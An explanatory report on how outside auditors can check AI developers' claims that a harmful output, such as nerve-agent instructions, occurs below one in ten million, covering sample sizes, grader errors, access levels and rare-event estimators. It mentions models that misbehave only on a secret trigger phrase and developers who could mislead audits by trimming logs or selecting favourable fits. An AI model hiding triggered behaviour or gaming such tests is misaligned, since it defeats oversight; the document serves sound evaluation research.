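# How outside auditors can check an AI developer's low-probability risk claims without full model access

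## What a "below one in ten million" claim asserts and what would support it

A low-probability claim about an AI model is a statement that a defined harmful event occurs at or below a specified small rate when the model is used in specified ways. For example, a developer might claim that its chatbot gives working instructions for making a nerve agent in fewer than one in ten million outputs. Regulators, insurers and business customers have reason to care about rates that small because the most popular chatbots answer billions of messages a day, enough for a one-in-ten-million event to happen daily.

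Most people who want to check such a claim work outside the company that makes it. The developer holds the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output), logs of users' questions and the model's answers, and the results of its own tests. An outside auditor usually has much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside it, and have days rather than weeks to work. How much of the claim they can check then depends on what the developer discloses alongside the number.

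### The parts of the claim

*Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the test is good evidence for the claim. These questions divide a claim about a rate into seven parts, any one of which can be false even if the other six are true.

| Part | What the developer has to state | One way it can be false |
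|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, standing instructions and filters under test | Users get a later version, or one without the filter |
| Reference distribution | The population of prompts or tasks over which the rate is an average | The test prompts are milder than real ones |
| Event | A definition on which two careful readers would agree | "Instructions" turns out to mean only complete instructions |
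| Grader | The person, program or model that decides whether an output counts | The grader overlooks events in some languages |
| Sampling procedure | How the tester drew prompts, how many answers it took for each, and when it stopped | Thousands of "separate" outputs come from one prompt |
| Counts | Outputs examined and events found | The tester dropped outputs that timed out |
| Estimator | The formula that turns the counts into a rate | The formula rests on an assumption that fails for rare events |

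The reference distribution is the easiest of these to get wrong in good faith. Suppose a model gives out nerve agent instructions in one of every 10,000 responses to chemistry prompts, and never in response to other prompts. If one live prompt in a thousand is about chemistry, the overall rate is one in ten million. If chemistry prompts are a tenth as common in the developer's test set, the measured rate is one in a hundred million. The average also hides differences between users, since someone who asks only about chemistry faces a rate of one in 10,000. And an average over ordinary users has little bearing on what a determined attacker can get, because the attacker chooses the prompts.

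The definition of the event needs similar care. It should cover whether an output counts if a separate filter blocks it before the user sees it, and whether it counts if the instructions contain an error that would make them fail. Reasonable people could disagree on both questions, and the answers could easily change the rate by a factor of ten.

An auditor can sometimes rule out direct counting as the estimator from the sample size alone. A developer that examined two million outputs cannot have established a rate below one in ten million by counting. It must have extrapolated, or used a method such as importance sampling, which draws outputs from a model that produces the event more often and then reweights the results. Either approach may be legitimate, but the auditor has to check its assumptions as well as the tally.

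Few public claims come with all of this. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chaudhury asked whether a reader could validate developers' published claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test protocol, and no access to the context in which the evaluation took place. Ambiguous wording leaves the event or the unit unclear. An incomplete protocol would usually leave out details of the sampling procedure or the grader, and an auditor without the evaluation context may be unable to reconstruct the model version or the prompts.

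Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small, but a larger study at the same conference found similar results. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark project. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no substantiation at all. These figures show how seldom readers could tell whether a claim was true, not how many claims were false.

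### Per output, per session, per user

"One in ten million" also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change what the claim means in practice more than most arguments about method. Published traffic data for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, illustrate this.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it expected to reach 700 million weekly users and that users sent more than three billion messages a day, according to Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700m weekly users over 4x from last year*. If each message draws one output, a rate of one in ten million outputs would mean about 300 events a day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users as of late September 2026. If weekly users still averaged about 4.3 messages a day, as in 2025, they would send roughly five billion messages a day, and the same rate would mean about 500 events.

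The extrapolation could be too high or too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which would raise the average, while the influx of new users would lower it. Search volume provides a rough cross-check. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, says ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put Google at about 14 billion searches a day in 2025, which would give ChatGPT about 2.8 billion. Fry's count leaves out plain writing and coding requests, so a total of several billion is plausible.

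The probability of the event depends on whether it is counted per output, per session or per user. If a session contains k outputs and each has an independent chance p of the event, the chance of at least one event in the session is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is very nearly kp for small p. One in ten million outputs is therefore about one in a million ten-output conversations. For an AI agent that produces a thousand outputs during a long task, it is one in 10,000 tasks. The average user, at 4.3 messages a day, sends about 1,560 a year and so has a yearly chance of roughly one in 6,400.

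A developer that meant "fewer than one *user* in ten million per week" would be making a much stronger claim. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that rate allows 120 affected people a week, or about 17 a day, while the per-output version allows 500 events a day. Both claims can be described as "below one in ten million", so an auditor who does not know the unit cannot tell which one the evidence supports.

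### How many clean outputs the claim needs

Suppose the tester draws N outputs independently from the reference distribution and the grader finds no harmful event among them. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest true rate still compatible with that result, meaning the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

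(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

N has to be about 30 million to bring the bound down to one in ten million. A clean run of one million outputs supports only "below three in a million". Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the constant from 3 to 4.6 and the required run from about 30 million to 46 million outputs.

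If one event occurs, the claim may still be true, but supporting it takes more trials. The number of events in a long run of rare, independent trials follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = Np, so the probability of seeing at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, which raises N to about 47 million. If two events occur, N rises to about 63 million.

These figures hold only if the tester fixes the stopping rule in advance. A developer might plan for 30 million outputs, see one event, and continue to 47 million in the hope of seeing no more. If its model's true rate is exactly one in ten million, it has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second. The total chance of wrongly passing is therefore 7.6%, so the advertised 95% confidence is actually about 92%. A developer that keeps extending the run can increase the error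 further. Developers should therefore disclose their stopping rule and any earlier runs they abandoned.

A developer whose claim is true can also fail the zero-event test. A model whose true rate is half the claimed one will produce 30 million outputs without an event only 22% of the time. Even a model whose true rate is a tenth of the claimed one will fail about one time in four. To pass reliably, a developer needs either a true rate far below the claimed one or a much longer run.

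The independence of the samples matters as much as their number. Suppose one prompt in ten million always triggers the harmful output and no other prompt ever does, so the true rate is one in ten million. A tester who draws a thousand answers to each of 30,000 prompts will have 30 million outputs, but a 99.7% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For this kind of failure the effective sample size is 30,000, which supports a bound of one in 10,000. The number of distinct prompts, and how the tester chose them, can therefore matter more than the total number of outputs.

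### What the grader misses

The calculation so far assumes that the grader catches every harmful event. If it misses 10% of them, the rate of detected events is 0.9p. A run with no detected events bounds that rate, so the bound on p becomes 3/(0.9N), and the required run grows from 30 million outputs to about 33 million. The required run is 60 million outputs if the grader misses half of all harmful events, and 300 million if it catches only a tenth of them.

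A 10% miss rate requires only a modest correction if the rate is known. Measuring it requires outputs known to be harmful, and for an event this rare the developer may have none from live use. It will probably write some or elicit them from a model. If the grader catches 90 of 100 such examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 16%, which raises the required run to 36 million outputs. Because each of the two bounds can fail 5% of the time, the combined statement has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. Worse, the constructed examples may be easier to spot than real ones. A grader that does well on blunt English examples might miss every event in which the model gives the same information in pieces over a long conversation. No correction factor can account for those misses, because the calibration set contains no such events.

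People cannot grade the whole run. At one minute per output, 30 million outputs would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. A program or another model has to grade the outputs first, with people reading what it flags. False alarms are tolerable because even one per 10,000 outputs leaves only 3,000 for people to read. An auditor with limited time would do better to read a random sample of the outputs that the grader *passed*, and to test the grader on harmful examples that the developer has not seen.

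### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing alone cannot support claims of extremely high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that their work responded to a requirement that certain safety-critical systems fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule above, 95% confidence in that figure requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. If the engineers change the program during that time, the hours logged before the change tested a different program.

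A Bayesian calculation shows how little assurance a clean run gives about future outputs. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior over all failure rates and then sees N clean outputs would estimate the chance of M further clean outputs at about N/(N + M). After 30 million clean outputs, there is about a 50% chance that the next 30 million will also be clean, and a less than 1% chance of a day of five billion outputs without a failure.

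The parallel with AI is not exact, because a developer can collect outputs much faster than hours of operation. At three billion messages a day, ChatGPT produces 30 million outputs in under a quarter of an hour. For a per-output claim about a popular chatbot, the number of outputs is therefore a smaller problem for the developer than the grader, the reference distribution and the model changing every few weeks. Collecting enough outputs is harder for an outsider who has to buy each one. For long agent tasks, testing time is again a serious obstacle for everyone, because 30 million tasks of two hours each would take about 6,800 years of machine time.

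An assessor can usually combine test results with evidence about how the developer built the system, how its predecessors behaved and what safeguards surround it. Suppose this evidence leaves the assessor 90% confident that the model never produces the event, with the other 10% on a rate of one in ten million. Then 7.5 million clean outputs, a quarter of what testing alone would need, would cut the 10% to 5%. But the saving depends on the prior. If the 90% is instead on a rate of one in twenty million, the two possibilities are harder to tell apart and the assessor needs 15 million clean outputs. Littlewood and Strigini considered combining evidence in this way. They accepted that it raises the level of reliability one can validate, but concluded that it does not raise it far enough to solve the problem.

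A more structured version of the reply uses the system's design. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true chance of a dangerous failure, which the assessor generally cannot know, from the probability the assessor can justify on the evidence. In this scheme, a complex component does the work and a second component, simple enough that it may contain no faults, guards against dangerous failures. The assessor can then justify an upper bound on the chance of system failure by multiplying the complex component's failure rate by the probability that the guard is imperfect. A model with a failure rate below one in 10,000, behind a guard with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, would meet the one-in-ten-million target, and supporting the model's rate would take only about 30,000 clean outputs.

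The claim then depends on the guard. A learned filter that reads the model's text is itself complex and fallible. A hard limit, such as the absence of any network connection between an agent and a payment system, is a better candidate for a perfect guard. The method therefore suits claims about what an agent can do to the outside world more than claims about what a chatbot writes. In either case, the developer has to disclose to the auditor how it built the guard.

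### Why developers withhold weights and logs

Full disclosure would settle most of these questions, but developers have several reasons to refuse it. The most obvious is theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the product and can remove its safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists model theft, manipulation and data theft among the threats to any remote evaluation, and nation-states among the likely attackers.

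Much narrower access can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. They add that evaluators who serve several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Logs raise privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' business. The logs may also contain hazardous material. If the event is the release of nerve agent instructions, the best evidence about it is the instructions themselves and the prompts that produced them.

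These reasons are serious, but they can also be convenient for developers. *Don't Trust the Process*, a paper on verifying AI systems, observes that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify limited access, and that the same limits make it easier to misrepresent a system's performance. Fear of theft is a reason to guard the weights, and privacy is a reason to guard the transcripts. Neither is a reason to withhold the unit, the number of outputs examined, the number of events found, the stopping rule or the formula, all of which a developer could publish now.

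### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Some material does need protection, and the practical question is how much of it an auditor should see and under what terms. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under EU law, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a phrase in the Code.

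AL1 is black-box access, in which the evaluator queries the model and reads its outputs, with minimal information about how the developer built it. The paper matches AL1 to the Code's "best practice" and suggests it may suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2, matched to "the state of the art", adds substantial information and grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the internals such as the probabilities of output words. The paper suggests it for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3, matched to "more innovative" processes, gives comprehensive information and white-box access, which includes the ability to inspect the model's internal activity and train it further. It might suit a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. These matches are the paper's own interpretation, and it says the standards will probably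 shift.

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for dangerous capability evaluations, which ask whether a model *can* do something, so a single success is enough to answer the question. Estimating a rate takes more evidence. At AL1 an auditor can in principle count events, but only with permission to send tens of millions of queries. Charnock and colleagues note that the usage limits on public products may prevent statistically significant results even in ordinary evaluations. At AL2 the auditor can see word probabilities, which allow more precise estimates from fewer samples. But no level of access to the model alone reveals the reference distribution, which is in the company's record of what its users ask.

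In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company supplies to audits that can rule out material deception by the company. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier developers in general. AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of the organisation, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. They think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, technically or organisationally. They also want every finding to state its conditions explicitly and lapse when they no longer hold, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

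For a low-probability claim, an auditor at the levels now within reach may recompute the bound, question the grader and interview the staff, but will still have to trust the developer on some points, mainly that the log is complete and that the model tested is the model in service. A developer that wanted to deceive its auditor could exploit either assumption.

A commitment removes one part of that trust. The developer takes a file, such as the weights, the test prompts or a log, adds random characters so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents, and runs the result through a function that produces a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file. Because nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint, an auditor who is later shown a file can tell whether it was swapped. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes preliminary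 work toward a related goal, confirming that the weights that answer users are the ones an auditor examined. But with a commitment, the auditor can detect only changes made after the fingerprint was published, so a developer can still delete the worst outputs from a log before committing to it.

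## Estimating rates too small to observe directly

A developer can estimate the probability of an event that it has never seen in ordinary testing. It can sample outputs from a model that misbehaves more often and correct for the difference, extend a trend from the riskiest prompts in its test set, or break the event into a chain of more common steps. Any of these methods can produce an estimate below one in ten million from far fewer than the 30 million outputs without the event that direct counting requires. They need fewer outputs because they make extra assumptions, which differ from method to method.

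### The origin of the problem

Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem "low probability estimation" and built a benchmark for it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, when inputs come from a precisely specified distribution and random sampling would almost never produce such an output. A sample with no such outputs looks the same whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

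Wu and Hilton chose a very simple event, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. The inputs were random strings drawn from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The models had only one, two or four layers, while large models have dozens. Models this small take little compute to run, so Wu and Hilton could draw 2³² samples, about 4.3 billion, to establish true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each estimation method about 65,500 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find the event reliably.

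Some of their methods searched for inputs that trigger the token and corrected for having searched. Others, which they call activation extrapolation, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and estimated the token's probability from the tail, without finding a trigger. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and the searches did better. But Wu and Hilton point out that a search can fail completely even when the probability is easy to calculate. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability. An auditor would face a similar difficulty with a model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger phrase.

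The tokens in real prompts depend on one another, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The harms that matter usually require a whole answer or a series of actions.

### Importance sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's whole answer would be harmful if someone sent the same prompt repeatedly. Their first experiment shows why one answer per prompt is a poor test. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

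To estimate such rates with fewer samples, let p(x) be the probability that the model under test, the target, gives output x to a fixed prompt. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as harmful and 0 if not. The rate for that prompt is the total probability of all harmful outputs:

Q = Σ p(x) h(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same output under a sampling model, which is a modified version of the target that gives harmful answers more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

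Q = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

In this form the sum is an average over outputs of the sampling model. A tester can therefore draw k outputs from that model and compute

Q ≈ (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) is the output's weight. If the sampling model produces a harmful answer a million times as often as the target does, that answer counts as a millionth of an event. The sampling model must be able to produce every harmful output that the target can. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate.

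A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The weight of a 200-token answer is therefore a product of 200 ratios, one per token. To recompute the weight, an auditor needs the probability of every token under both models.

Suppose a developer draws ten outputs from the sampling model and the grader marks four as harmful. The numbers below are invented. Each output's probability is tiny because any answer can be worded in many ways.

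| Harmful output | Probability under the target | Probability under the sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁵² | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |
| C | 10⁻⁶¹ | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| D | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

The weights add up to 1.21 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing by ten outputs gives an estimate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁷, so a claim of "below one in ten million" fails. If the developer reports the target's probability for output D as 10⁻⁴⁷, D's weight falls to 10⁻⁷ and the estimate to 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. The claim then passes at less than a third of the limit, although the other nine outputs and all the grades are the same.

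The error could be hard to see. If D is 200 tokens long, a tenfold understatement requires the target's token probabilities to be only about 1.1% too low on average. One internal check is that the weights should average about 1 over *all* sampled outputs, harmful or not. If the developer understated every token probability by 1.1% and every output were 200 tokens long, that average would drop to about 0.1 and an auditor would notice. But an error confined to the harmful outputs would not show up, because their weights are far too small to move the average. The auditor would do better to recompute the token probabilities of the few harmful outputs with the largest weights, since D alone supplies 83% of the estimate in the example.

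A more awkward problem arises when one kind of harmful output never appears in the sample. For example, the target might give dangerous instructions in English once in ten million answers and in Welsh once in a million, while the sampling model gives them often in English but only once in 100,000 answers in Welsh. A run of 1,000 samples then has a 99% chance of containing no harmful Welsh output, and the estimate will be close to one in ten million when the true rate is eleven times that. In the remaining 1% of runs, a Welsh output with a weight of about 0.1 will raise the estimate to around one in 10,000, some 90 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but an auditor who sees a single run will nearly always see an estimate that is too low.

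### How far the evidence for importance sampling reaches

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against brute-force sampling, drawing 10,000 samples from the target for each query. Importance sampling generally matched those results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for milder failings, such as flattery or made-up facts in response to leading questions, where it needed about 5% of the samples that plain sampling did.

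The size of the brute-force runs also limits the comparison. A run of 10,000 outputs will usually miss an event much rarer than one in 10,000, and the comparison excludes queries for which brute force found no harmful outputs. Even a brute-force rate of one in 1,000 is based on only ten harmful outputs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Nobody has used this kind of comparison to check the method at one in ten million, a thousand times rarer than the rarest events the runs could be expected to detect.

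The method still produces smaller estimates. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, its estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model was 5 × 10⁻¹². An auditor would need about 600 billion clean outputs to support a bound that low by direct counting. The estimate may be right, but the experiment gives little reason to trust it to within a factor of ten, or even a thousand.

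It would also be weak evidence about the model's general behaviour. The researchers used Grok-3 to reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at trickery. Phi-4's estimated rate for the riskiest rewording of the same request was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the estimate rose from zero to 14%. These larger rates are easier to test, and a direct check on 100 of the requests supports the pattern. With 100 samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B produced a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewordings.

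To support a low-probability claim, a developer still has to average the estimates for individual prompts over the reference distribution. More precise estimates for individual prompts do not reveal dangerous prompts missing from the test set.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to predict how a model will behave on prompts outside the test set. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability (Q above), the chance that a single sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then ask how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts.

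The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the fraction of prompts that score above some level s. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

ln S ≈ a × s + b

Here a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the relationship is linear for one of them, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set by ordinary least squares. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score at which S equals 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

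In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the size of the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The exponent therefore shrinks from 4 to 3, then to 2.25, 1.69, 1.27 and 0.95. The forecast elicitation probability is about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts and about 11% for the riskiest of ten million.

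Suppose the developer claims that fewer than one prompt in ten million has more than a 10% chance of eliciting the behaviour. The line gives 1.5 prompts in ten million, so the claim narrowly fails. But if the developer had measured the first point as 1.3 in 10,000 instead of 1.0, the forecast would drop to about 0.6 in ten million and the claim would pass. A higher measurement on a milder prompt lowers the forecast because it makes the risk appear to climb more slowly. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an overstated probability errs on the side of caution.

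That claim concerns prompts with a high chance of eliciting the behaviour. The rate per output in the same example is at least one in a million, since one prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour at least once in 10,000 outputs. Jones and colleagues forecast both kinds of quantity, along with the risk of the single worst prompt, so a developer should say which one its claim refers to.

### How good the forecasts were

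To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all settings combined, the results for worst-prompt misuse risk were weaker, with 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten and an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that fell outside that range must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time and had larger errors.

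In most of these tests, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling answers and grading them. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would exceed a 50% success rate. That is closer to what a developer would need to know, but the experiment covered only 10,000 prompts per setting.

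A claim about one prompt in ten million would extend the line further than any test in the paper did. The ten highest of the 900 scores run from the top one in 90 to the top one in 900, so the fitted points span a single power of ten. The 86% result extends the line by two more, and no test went beyond three. Based on the same 900 prompts, a one-in-ten-million claim would extend it by just over four, and a forecast for a day of five billion prompts by almost seven.

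Jones and colleagues argue that the forecasts could carry over to much larger deployments, because on a logarithmic plot even billions of queries require only a little more extrapolation. This is fair if the line stays straight, but a rare type of prompt that works differently from those in the test set, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, could bend it. An auditor could not foresee that bend from ten points within a single power of ten. The experiments also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, whereas in deployment attackers change their prompts in response to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

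The developer could stay within the tested range by starting with more prompts. Limiting the extrapolation to two powers of ten would take 100,000 prompts, or 50 million outputs at 500 samples each, which is more than the direct count would need. Allowing three powers of ten would cut the total to five million. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning prompts early when they are unlikely to rank among the riskiest, which would reduce the number of outputs further. The auditor would then also need the stopping rule for each prompt.

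### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the rates in Wu and Hilton's benchmark with a different method, multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a sequence of fairly common ones. The method needs a score that shows how close the model came to the event, even when the event did not happen. Here the score compares the target token with its most likely alternative, and the event occurs when the target token is the more likely of the two.

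If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising thresholds that end at the event itself, then

P(event) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

Parulekar and Liu start with 2,000 points and set each threshold so that roughly 40% of them are above it. The method discards the rest, copies the remaining points until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take a point back below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. About 18 rounds are enough to reach a rate of one in ten million, since 0.4^18 is slightly less than that.

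Small errors can compound across rounds. If the estimated survival fraction is 10% too low in every round, the estimated final rate after 18 rounds will be too low by a factor of almost seven.

The points are activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to choosing a token, rather than pieces of text. The method moves them according to a probability distribution fitted to real examples, and some of the points it finds may correspond to no possible input. The estimates also depend heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution. In a small test on the hardest type of input, with 12 target tokens, the estimate was at least a thousand times too low for 8% of tokens with the default heavy-tailed distribution and for 92% with an ordinary bell curve. An auditor who saw only the final estimates could not tell which distribution the developer had used.

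Unlike the experiments on whole answers, these tests reach the relevant range, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. But they use the same one-, two- and four-layer models and the same single-token events as the original benchmark. Even the "true" rates are uncertain at the low end, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their method is "not a formal safety-certification method".

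### The best estimator depends on the cost of being wrong

Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with earlier methods and found that which method did best depended on how they scored errors. The original benchmark used a score of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so underestimates are penalized more heavily, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

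Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), an activation extrapolation method from the original benchmark, came closest to matching splitting's performance. QLD splits each sampled activation into two components and recombines components from different samples as if they were independent. This turns about 65,500 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The components are not fully independent, and in practice QLD tends to overestimate the rarest rates.

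When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, splitting had a lower average loss than QLD on the one-layer model (17 against 67) and the four-layer model, and the two methods were nearly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, QLD had the lower loss on all three models, with about 8 against 670 on the one-layer model. Splitting was usually closer to the truth, but its occasional severe underestimates greatly increased its loss under the heavier penalty.

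The search methods that did best in Wu and Hilton's experiments did much worse in Parulekar and Liu's, often returning zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs using the known true rates before scoring them, while Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. They also fixed an error in the QLD code. A developer estimating an unknown rate can't make that adjustment, so the raw comparison is more relevant to an audit.

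A low-probability claim sets an upper limit, so an auditor has good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate. Such a method can still underestimate, however. On the two-layer model, QLD's average loss under the heavy penalty was about 2,000, which only severe underestimates could produce. The developer should choose its estimator and scoring rule before it sees the results, and report the other estimators' results too.

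### What the developer would have to disclose

With the right files, an auditor could redo any of these calculations on a laptop. Checking that the inputs are genuine takes much more access. The table shows what the files should contain and what it would take to verify them.

| Item to disclose | Method | What an auditor needs to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The query set and how the developer chose it | All | Records of real use to compare it with |
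| Every sampled output and its grade, including harmless ones | Importance sampling | An independent grader |
| Per-token probabilities under both models | Importance sampling | A way to get both models' probabilities for a given text |
| The sampling model | Importance sampling | Supervised access on the developer's systems |
| The elicitation probability of every test prompt, with the fitted points marked | Tail extrapolation | Repeated sampling, or token probabilities |
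| Thresholds, survival fractions and the fitted distribution | Multilevel splitting | The model's internal activations |
| Failed fits, abandoned runs and rejected estimators | All | Dated records of each attempt |

The auditor needs to know whether the query set comes from a public benchmark, another model or replayed production conversations. For tail extrapolation, the auditor needs the total number of prompts as well as the ten fitted points, because the same ten scores lead to different forecasts if they come from 900 prompts rather than 9,000.

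Failed fits matter because a developer can try several test sets and publish only the lowest forecast. If each forecast has a 34% chance of being too low, as in the misuse experiments, the lowest of five independent forecasts has an 87% chance of being too low. Committing publicly to the query set and fitting rule before running the tests would make this harder, but it would not reveal runs made before the commitment.

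Most of the list requires no access to model internals. An auditor can examine the queries, grades, fitted points and failed fits as ordinary files, and can check elicitation probabilities that are high enough to observe by sending prompts to the model. Verifying the importance weights requires token probabilities from both the target model and the sampling model, which is grey-box access, or AL2 in Charnock and colleagues' terms. Angell and colleagues needed the target's model weights to make their sampling model, but an auditor could check the results through an interface that accepts a text and returns its probability under each model. The sampling model is an unsafe version of the product, so the developer has a good reason to keep it on its own systems. Multilevel splitting, in the form that Parulekar and Liu tested, requires the most access. To verify the fitted distribution and the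 survival fractions, an auditor has to read the model's activations and feed altered ones back in, which requires white-box access, or AL3.

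## OpenAI's replayed conversations and what outsiders can measure through an API

All the estimators above need queries that resemble real use, and usually only the developer has them. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method it calls deployment simulation, which uses real ChatGPT conversations. Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays these conversations with the new model, counts the bad replies, and later compares that count with what users received. The method cannot measure rates anywhere near one in ten million, but later evidence can contradict its forecasts, and outsiders can copy part of it with public data and an API account.

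### How the replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test that uses recent conversations with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages uniformly at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if the chosen message asks for a total after ten messages about a household budget, the new model receives the whole exchange up to that request and gives its own total.

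An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track. The team then fixes its list of categories and has a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, label the replies for each category. The team freezes the share of bad replies in each category as its forecast. After release, it runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

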